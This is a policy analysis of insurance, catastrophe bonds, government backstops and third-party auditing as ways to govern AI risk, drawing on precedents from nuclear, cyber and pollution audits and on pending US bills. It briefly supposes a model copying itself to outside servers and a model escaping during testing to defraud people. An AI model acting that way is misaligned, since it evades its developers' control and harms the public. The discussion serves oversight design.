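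Four of the formula's 37 authors, including Trout, work for AIUC, whose certification and insurance business benefits if insurers accept test scores as a substitute for claims data. Several others work for insurers or brokers. These interests don't make the formula wrong, and its structure is conventional, but outsiders should check whether test scores can make up for missing claims data.

Insurers could find out fairly soon whether large differences in test scores predict differences in claims. Suppose one group of agents fails 1 time in 10,000 on the test and another fails 3 times in 10,000, and their claims follow the same pattern, averaging one a year per agent in the first group and three in the second. If the claims are independent and the agents do similar work, an insurer would need about ten agents in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year.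 It would need about 145 in each if one group produced only 20 per cent more claims than the other. Until insurers have such results, a threefold gap in test scores is a sensible reason to charge two companies different prices, but a gap of a few per cent is not.

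## Whether insurance reduces harm, and which losses it cannot carry

Insurers can reward careful companies with lower premiums, but insurance also creates moral hazard, because companies have less reason to prevent losses that their insurer will cover. Legal scholars disagree about how often the incentive from lower premiums outweighs the moral hazard.

### When an insurer can improve on liability

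In December 2025, Trout proposed a way to predict whether insurance reduces harm. It compares an insured company with an uninsured one that must pay for any harm it causes. If the uninsured company were rational, well informed and able to pay in full, it would already take every precaution worth its cost, and an insurer could only weaken its incentives. Insurance can therefore reduce harm only where something has distorted those incentives, and only if the insurer's correction outweighs the moral hazard it creates.

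Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the company an average of $10 million a year, so the company pays for it. If the company insures the whole $2 billion at a premium that doesn't depend on the safeguard, the insurer gets the $10 million saving and the company has no financial reason to keep the safeguard. If the insurer checks for the safeguard and cuts the premium by $10 million, the company has only as much reason to keep it as it had without insurance.

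Insurers may be able to do more at frontier developers, because Trout finds several pressures that already make them take too little care:

- Developers are racing for market share, and money spent on safety could cost a developer its place in the race.
- A developer pays for all of its own safety research, but competitors get much of the benefit.
- One serious accident could damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power, yet each developer would rather leave prevention to the others.
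- Young companies tend to neglect rare disasters, and the developer most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

Insurers can correct some of these distortions better than others. Suppose a safety study would cost $100 million and save each of five developers $40 million in expected claims. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $200 million and have good reason to fund it. If each developer had a different insurer, no insurer would pay for it alone either. American car insurers solved a similar problem by jointly funding an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, but Trout acknowledges that such cooperation is the exception.

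Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most in rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders. Insurance has less to correct when the victims are customers, because customers can leave. The forty-person company's wrong refund promises mostly hurt its customers, the retailers, who can drop the agent if they keep losing money. An insurer can still help by giving retailers information about the agent that they would struggle to gather themselves.

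### A $300 million precaution

Judgment-proofness, where a developer can cause more harm than it can pay for, is the standard example of a distortion that insurance can correct. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by 0.5 per cent of $100 billion, or $500 million, so it is worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion. The precaution saves it 0.5 per cent of that, or $50 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $300 million.

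Now suppose the developer must buy insurance that starts paying once its own assets run out. The insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution and charges exactly the expected claims. With cover of *C*, the precaution saves the developer

0.005 × ($10 billion + *C*)

a year, partly through a smaller risk to its own assets and partly through a lower premium. The saving reaches $300 million when *C* is $50 billion.

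| Cover on top of the developer's assets | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | What the precaution saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $250 million | $300 million |
| $90 billion | $900 million | $450 million | $500 million |

Trout roughly estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, based on the largest policies for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators. Even twice that amount would leave the developer below the $50 billion at which the precaution pays for itself.

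The example favors insurance because it assumes perfect pricing. If the insurer passed on only half of the reduction in expected claims, the precaution would cost the developer more than it saved, because the saving would be at most $275 million, even with $90 billion of cover.

Refusing to sell the cover unless the developer took the precaution would work only if the developer needed insurance and could not get it elsewhere on easier terms. On a $20 billion policy, the precaution saves the insurer only $100 million in expected claims. A competitor could offer the same cover without the condition for $200 million, and the developer would prefer this to paying $400 million in total, $100 million for the policy and $300 million for the precaution.

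However, the example may overstate how careless the developer would be, because it counts only current assets, and the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this loss makes some companies more careful. If an accident would wipe out a business worth $60 billion to its owners, the precaution is worth 0.5 per cent of that, or $300 million, even without insurance. The same model predicts too little care when a company is more afraid of running out of money than of causing an accident, so a startup with two months of cash left would probably skip the precaution.

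### Conditions for reducing harm

An insurer needs both the means and the incentive to correct a distortion. Trout groups the conditions by whether they concern the policyholder, the risk, the insurer or the market.

| | Insurance is more likely to reduce harm | Insurance is less likely to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | A young company that neglects rare disasters | An established company that already manages such risks well |
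| Risk | Rare, large accidents for which the law clearly assigns liability | Risks that change quickly, or claims that lawyers can defeat more cheaply than engineers can prevent |
| Insurer | A specialist that has its own money at stake and is independent of each policyholder | A captive that belongs entirely to the company it insures |
| Market | One insurer, or a few that cooperate, so they keep the benefit of their safety research | Many insurers that win customers by cutting prices and demands |

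Frontier AI only partly fits this table. The industry is young, and a specialist would need to cover only a few companies. But the technology changes quickly, the law is unsettled, and insurers are reluctant to cover the largest risks. Trout therefore thinks insurance could reduce harm in frontier AI considerably, but doubts that the market will achieve this without government help.

Crude pricing can still have some effect. Trout notes that a premium based on a company's size and use of AI rises as the company grows or uses more AI, even if the insurer knows nothing about its safeguards. Such a premium discourages expansion but doesn't reward a company for making each use safer.

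### What cyber insurance shows

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but question how far they can act as regulators. Trout draws on their work for examples of insurers that failed to control moral hazard, underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information.

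Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply the lessons of cyber insurance to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that lead companies to reduce safety risks.

In cyber insurance, avoiding blame for a breach can cost less than preventing one. After an attack, an insurer sometimes supplies lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. The insurer may pay less in damages, but the policyholder doesn't learn how the attacker got in. If an AI agent leaked a shopper's address, an insurer could do the same, leaving the fault in place to affect other shoppers. Trout agrees that cyber insurers do this, and thinks governments should address it by requiring disclosure and assigning liability more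 clearly.

Cyber insurers have also had some success. They now broadly agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company that installs it to get insurance has changed its behaviour, but it might have installed it soon anyway, so counting the companies that meet the requirement could exaggerate the insurers' influence.

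The gap in loss ratios between cyber insurers, described in the previous section, is weaker evidence, because the insurers with the lowest ratios may have chosen safer customers rather than made their customers safer.

Suppose 500 careful companies each have a 2 per cent chance of a claim in a year, and 500 careless companies each have a 6 per cent chance. One insurer accepts only the careful companies and expects 10 claims, while another insures the careless ones and expects 30. The first insurer has a better record, but its selection of careful companies has not reduced the total, which is still 40. If its requirements led half of the careless companies to become careful, the total would fall to 30.

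Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following the same companies before and after their insurer introduced a requirement, and comparing them with similar companies whose insurers did not.

### Nuclear plants, operating theatres and oil wells

Nuclear insurance is good evidence that insurers can estimate a rare risk. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. Trout reports that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

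Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Insurers inspected plants and set the safety-based premiums described earlier. They could do little to reduce claims by picking safe customers, because American law requires operators to carry liability insurance and one pool, American Nuclear Insurers, supplies it. A change in operators' behaviour is therefore a more plausible explanation for the decline than customer selection. But government inspectors and the industry's own safety organisation also demanded improvements, so nobody can say how much of the decline was due to insurers.

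In medicine, insurers' most useful contribution may have been their records. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to study malpractice claims that insurers had closed. In 1989, reviewers of 1,175 claims judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. Devices that track the oxygen in a patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in their breath became standard around the same time, and anaesthesia became much safer.

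Selection can't easily explain an improvement across a whole profession, but insurers don't deserve all the credit. Doctors analysed the claims and wrote the standards, and the society had adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, before the 1989 review. The devices were also getting better. AI insurers could make a similar contribution by giving researchers detailed records of closed claims, even if they priced risk poorly themselves. They would need to agree on what to record and overcome policyholders' reluctance to disclose failures.

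The clearest evidence on judgment-proof companies comes from the oil industry. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which Trout cites, examined the effects of a Texas rule requiring oil and gas producers to have bonds that could pay for environmental damage. About 6 per cent of producers promptly left the market, mostly small ones that tended to have poor environmental records. Pollution problems then fell sharply.

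Some of that improvement came from selection, because the worst producers left. But those producers stopped drilling, whereas a company that one cyber insurer rejects can keep operating with another insurer or none. A mandate can therefore reduce harm by removing risky companies, even if the rest learn nothing from it. It can also remove small companies that were safe but couldn't afford the bond.

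### The cover that OpenAI and Anthropic have

Little is publicly known about frontier developers' insurance. The figure of up to $300 million for OpenAI's cover comes from an October 2025 Financial Times report. Insurance Journal (2025) repeats it but adds that another source put the amount significantly lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need to pay for a series of multibillion-dollar legal claims. Even $300 million would be 1.5 per cent of the $20 billion that Trout considers the commercial limit.

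OpenAI had also considered insuring itself with money from investors and discussed creating a captive insurer. Neither the discussions nor the $300 million figure shows what coverage OpenAI has now. A captive would ensure that some money was available for victims but would provide little outside supervision.

Cover is scarce partly because insurers choose not to offer it. In *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Aon's Kevin Kalinich says the industry doesn't yet have "enough capacity" for model providers. He has also warned about failures that hit many customers at once.

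Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its October 2026 filing, saying its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a broader warning that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

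The warning suggests that Anthropic doesn't think its insurance would cover a catastrophe. It doesn't show that Anthropic expects one, because companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The filing also gives some support to Trout's argument about competition, since Anthropic warned that delaying or restricting a model for more safety testing could affect its competitive position.

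Anthropic's IPO filing shows that the cost of ordinary lawsuits can also exceed a developer's insurance coverage. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's policies did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It is unclear how much of the settlement Anthropic is paying from its own funds, according to EconoFact. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has made uncapped promises to reimburse others and that its directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive.

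Anthropic is much richer than the developer in the worked example. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing. In 2025 Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI startups, though possibly not Anthropic. That liability would be about 15 per cent of the $131 billion.

Anthropic could still struggle to pay for a larger disaster. It has promised much of its money to suppliers, and its revenue and share price might collapse just as the claims arrived. But for liabilities of up to $20 billion, the other distortions Trout describes, such as competition and overconfidence, are now a stronger reason for insurance than judgment-proofness.

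### Losses beyond any private policy

For scale, Trout cites the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which cost about $10 billion worldwide; the CrowdStrike computer outage of 2024, which cost some tens of billions; and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so a loss as large as the pandemic's would be more than fourteen times that amount. Insurers also need that capital for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they cover.

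Insurance policies exclude some kinds of loss whatever their size. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If an AI system helped someone disable a power grid, the loss could fall under two of these exclusions. A company also cannot insure against harm it causes on purpose.

Human extinction is uninsurable because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. Insurance might still reduce that risk indirectly, if the safeguards against a $10 billion accident also helped prevent something worse. Controls that stop a model from copying itself to outside servers might do both. But an insurer would have no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that helped only in the worst case.

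### Requiring developers to insure

Trout favours a narrow law that requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, with high limits and no pure captives. A broader law with low limits would mostly cover routine losses, for which developers already have stronger incentives and better access to insurance. (Trout completed this research before joining AIUC, without its funding.)

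The strongest objection to mandatory insurance is that insurers may not supply the required cover. If the law required the $50 billion in the worked example, developers couldn't comply and would have to stop work, but if it required only $20 billion, the precaution still wouldn't pay for itself. A mandate would also let insurers halt an industry by withdrawing cover. According to CSIS, insurers removed war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, which made passage too financially risky for shipowners.

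The government could respond by requiring insurers to offer cover through a joint underwriting company, which pools their money for a risk they won't accept separately. This would make some cover available, but the insurers would probably charge high premiums for a risk they hadn't chosen.

Alternatively, the law could require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm themselves. A developer with $60 billion in assets would have the same reason to take the $300 million precaution as one with $10 billion in assets and $50 billion of insurance. But without an insurer, it wouldn't get an outside inspection. Only a few of the richest developers could meet the requirement.

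### An insurer owned by the developers

Developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each would pay according to its risk and have reason to watch the others, because they would share the losses. Trout thinks mutuals have the best record of combining financial protection with supervision, and cites Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers some of the American nuclear industry's risks. American law already exempts insurers from many federal competition rules, though a mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer.

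Sharing losses is harder in AI because it has so few large developers. After a major nuclear accident, the operators of nearly a hundred American reactors would have to contribute to a fund that, with their ordinary insurance, totals roughly $16 billion. Five AI developers would each have to promise $10 billion to provide $50 billion of cover. An accident bad enough to require that cover could also ruin public trust in all five when they needed to raise the money.

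The members might also write lenient rules, since they would all have to follow them. They would hesitate to show one another their safety failures because they are fierce competitors. Independent inspectors could report each company's risk to the mutual while keeping its secrets, but the developers would have to give those inspectors real authority.

### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond draws on investors' money as well as insurers' capital. Investors pay in advance and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which goes to the insurer or company that arranged the bond. The money is already set aside, so victims can count on it. The insurer Beazley arranged the first catastrophe bond for cyber risk in 2023, for $45 million, which is tiny by frontier developers' standards.

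Suppose a developer issues a $10 billion bond that pays out if the developer causes a disaster, and the chance of that is 1 per cent a year. The expected loss to investors is $100 million a year. If they want five percentage points more than a safe investment pays, the developer has to pay them an extra $500 million a year. The developer may not issue the bond unless the law requires it.

Investors in catastrophe bonds would do little to make an AI developer safer. They rarely inspect the business behind a bond, and they usually fix the interest rate for several years, so a developer that took precautions after the sale wouldn't pay less interest until it issued its next bond. Many investors buy these bonds because hurricanes don't generally cause stock market crashes, but an AI disaster might. It would also be hard to specify what counts as a disaster. Instruments can measure wind speed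 within hours, while a court might take years to decide whether an AI model caused a financial collapse.

### A government backstop

Governments may end up paying for a catastrophe whether or not they agree to in advance, because they can't credibly promise to abandon the victims or let a vital industry fail. If developers expect a free rescue, they have less reason to prevent a disaster. A government that agrees in advance to cover these losses can charge for the coverage and set conditions on it.

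The United States created a government backstop for terrorism insurance after insurers retreated from the market in 2001. The government shares insurers' largest losses and can recover some of the money later through charges on policyholders. Trout writes that the programme brought private cover back. But its charges hardly vary with risk, and there is evidence that insurers are less careful under it than under comparable programmes in other rich countries.

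Suppose the developer in the worked example has $20 billion of private cover and the government covers the remaining $70 billion of a $100 billion disaster. If the government charges nothing, the $300 million precaution still saves the developer only $150 million. If the government charges its expected loss, the fee falls from $700 million to $350 million when the developer takes the precaution. The developer then saves $500 million in total, more than the precaution costs. For disasters too large for any private insurer, such a fee would work mainly as a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on prevention.

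The main objection is that governments price risk badly. The US flood insurance programme has had persistent trouble with pricing and financing, even though there is far more data on floods than on AI risks. Developers would also lobby for low fees. But the fee doesn't have to be exact to be useful. If the government passed on only half the reduction in its expected loss, the precaution would still save the developer $325 million, enough to make it worthwhile.

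## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Insurers, investors and customers often rely on audits they did not commission. The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please its client.

### Why a paid auditor may go easy

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $20,000 a year from the forty-person company and expects to keep it as a client for four more years. If the auditor fails the customer-service agent, the company will hire someone else and the auditor will lose $80,000. If the auditor wrongly passes the agent, it has a 5 per cent chance of being found out and losing $1 million in business. The expected cost of the false pass is $50,000, which is less than the auditor would lose by failing the agent. If an outsider rechecked enough audits to raise the chance of discovery to 10 per cent, the expected cost would be $100,000, and the auditor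 would lose less by failing the agent.

An auditor can favor the company it audits without lying. It can read an ambiguous promise leniently or stop looking after the first batch of conversations with no violations, and it may not notice the bias.

For evaluators of frontier developers, access can matter more than fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test its next model, so they may soften their findings even if a charity pays their salaries. Changing who pays would not solve this unless evaluators also had a right to test the next model.

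### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm they hire. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

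Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
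- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant met a pollution limit, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

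Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which stood to lose the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, for instance, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. They also have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

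AI auditors could copy the repeat visits most easily where the audit measures something definite. A second tester could rerun a sample of the refund conversations on a saved copy of the agent and compare the failure rates. It would be harder to recheck an opinion that a developer's safeguards against biological weapons are adequate, because two honest experts might disagree.

### Credit ratings before 2008

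Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrowers they rate usually pay their fees. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave good ratings to very risky loans. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, an essay by the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht, notes that the agencies came under serious scrutiny only after the crash.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that tie the errors to the agencies' commercial interests. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more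 where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but different methods alone would not obviously explain why the gap between the two agencies grew with the money involved.

Regulators in many countries also used credit ratings, so borrowers had reason to buy them even if investors doubted their accuracy. If an AI certificate protected its holder in court, a developer might likewise want it for that protection alone and look for the verifier most likely to grant it.

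### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or is exempt.

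The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

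These are mainly faults of scope and enforcement. A randomly assigned auditor paid from a public fund would make no difference to an employer that never commissions an audit. In Gujarat, by contrast, roughly 70 per cent of plants submitted their audits each year, and the problem was what the auditors reported. Auditors under New York's law may also be lenient, but so few reports have been published that there is little evidence either way. The law also sets no pass mark, so even an honest audit that finds a large gap between men and women doesn't by itself put the employer in breach.

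### Other ways to choose and pay

| Arrangement | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor may lack the right skills, or take a bribe |
| A common fund, filled by a levy on the industry | The company can't withhold payment | Whoever runs the fund may set fees too low for proper work |
| Selection by an insurer | The auditor's client loses money if the auditor misses a risk | The insurer cares mainly about losses it has insured |
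| Public auditors | They don't need the company's business | Governments hire slowly and may lack specialists |
| Liability for negligent audits | A careless pass becomes more expensive | The auditor may be unable to pay, or may refuse risky clients |

Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and the organisations they work for specialise. If a biosecurity team were randomly assigned to look for deceptive behaviour, the audit would be independent but poor. Auditors of ordinary business agents are easier to interchange, since much of their work is checking logs, settings and policies.

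Holding auditors liable works badly for the largest risks, because a small audit firm, like a small AI company, could not pay the damages. The threat of losing the right to audit may deter it more.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compare who audits in nine settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and a few firms dominate the market. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They would leave governance audits, security audits and black-box tests largely to private firms under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. Their study describes how industries divide the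 work but doesn't measure whether this prevents harm.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no single model because there is so little evidence. Funders in their own field also have interests at stake. According to Fortune, the backers of Brundage's institute include AIUC and Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers.

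### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests agents against it, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certified companies become eligible for. It also accredits the audit firms, whereas outside bodies accredit the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports the critic Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. For example, AIUC might improve the standard by making a test tougher, but lose both a certification customer and an insurance customer as a result.

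AIUC's founders reply that claims on certified agents would cost AIUC money directly, so it has good reason to test them properly. Rating agencies had no comparable stake in the debts they rated. Combining the roles also means that a vendor seeking the certificate can't shop for a more lenient tester, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. The vendor does choose the firm that reviews its documents.

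The reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, which public accounts of its insurance don't specify. The unnamed insurers behind ElevenLabs' policy probably carry at least part of the risk.

Suppose a weak agent would bring in a premium of $195,000 but cause expected claims of $400,000, a shortfall of $205,000. If AIUC earned a commission of $39,000 on the sale and bore a share *s* of the shortfall, its expected result would be

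$39,000 − *s* × $205,000

On these invented figures, AIUC would gain about $29,000 by certifying the agent if it had a 5 per cent share, and would lose money only if its share exceeded 19 per cent. The insurers behind it might eventually notice the losses and withdraw, which would discipline AIUC even if its share were small, but AIUC could issue bad certificates for a year or more before that happened.

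AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing its share of losses. It could also assign an accredited audit firm to each vendor instead of letting the vendor choose. This would take little extra work because AIUC already keeps the list of firms.

### Proposals for licensed verifiers

A government could leave auditing to private firms but control which firms may do it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. The scheme would draw on private specialists' knowledge of AI while leaving elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable.

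*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that participation be voluntary. Developers that met a private body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, and argues that juries would otherwise write the first AI safety standards case by case. Ball thinks a developer should probably still face liability if its own model escaped during testing and began defrauding people.

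Fathom, where Ball was then a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom favours voluntary verification for ordinary harm to people and property, but says it should not be optional for catastrophic risks because the stakes are too high.

All three proposals rely on competition between verifiers. Verifiers will improve their tests if customers and insurers reward accurate verdicts, but if developers mainly want a pass, verifiers will compete to give one. The threat of losing a licence is meant to prevent that, but disasters are too rare to give the government much evidence to act on. A lax verifier overseeing five developers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, would go about twenty years on average before the first one. The government therefore has to check the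 verifier's methods and repeat some of its tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Leicht objects that a private verifier has no power to stop a dangerous release. A liability shield also attracts developers only while the threat of lawsuits is real and unpredictable, so the scheme's supporters have less reason to want clearer liability law.

### The bills from California to Congress

| Measure | Participation | Effect of verification | Status |
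|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Voluntary | Shield from tort liability | Failed in the 2025–26 session |
| Virginia's study | None yet | None yet | Legislature ordered the study in April 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Voluntary | Help in court, but no complete shield | Became law in spring 2026 |
| Ohio's bill | Voluntary | Court presumes the developer took reasonable care unless shown otherwise | Introduced |
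| Federal FRONTIER Act | Compulsory for the largest developers | Meets a legal duty, with fines for refusal | In committee at the last recorded action |

SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, would have had California's attorney general license the private standard-setters. Connecticut's version is more cautious. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot lasting several years, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The certificate only helps a company defend itself, so a victim can still argue that the company was careless. The Ohio bill that Hadfield and Freedman describe has a similar effect.

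The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two reviews. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

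The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide a bad report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. This partly answers Leicht's objection. Officials could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, although the bill sets no minimum number of these checks and doesn't require a different IVO to do them.

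The bill relies much more on licences than on lawsuits to discipline IVOs. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified prove to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, not just carelessness. That immunity may be necessary to persuade small organisations to examine dangerous models, but it makes the quality of government supervision more important.

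Fathom welcomed the bill because it holds developers and verifiers to one public standard. Other groups and politicians objected to its effect on the states. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit duties on developers. Representative Chip Roy called such preemption a "non-starter" when an earlier draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

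Sponsors from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### Letting an insurer choose

The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would still typically select and pay their own verifiers under these schemes. The FRONTIER Act restricts developers to licensed bodies but still lets them choose which one. Fathom has similarly criticised OpenAI's proposals because they would let developers hire their own auditors without a licensing system. Anthropic's proposals would do more to solve the problem, because they include pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

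The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer's risk would lose its own money, so it would have good reason to hire a demanding auditor and believe an unfavorable report.

However, the developer would still choose its insurer. It could pick the one with the easiest conditions, which might be the one that understood the risk least. An insurer also has no financial reason to care about losses above its policy limit. And insurers aren't yet equipped for the job. CSIS notes that they can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the controls they claim. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and still never developed the verification that would have let insurers discipline customers as well as set prices.

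Combining the two schemes looks more promising. The government could license auditors, the insurer could choose one from the list, and officials could repeat a random sample of the audits. The insurer's financial stake would encourage accuracy about insured losses, while the government's repeat audits would address the disasters that no insurer can pay for.

### Which laws require outside assessment

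Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety disclosures but not outside audits. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement doesn't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

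Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations, at least when they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and complies with the code is presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and Chinese AI companies among those that had not signed.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois's auditors will check whether developers follow their own published frameworks. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass. The developer will also choose and pay the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes a rule that the payment may not depend on the result. This prevents a developer from offering a bonus for passing, but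 a developer that fails can still hire a different auditor the next year.
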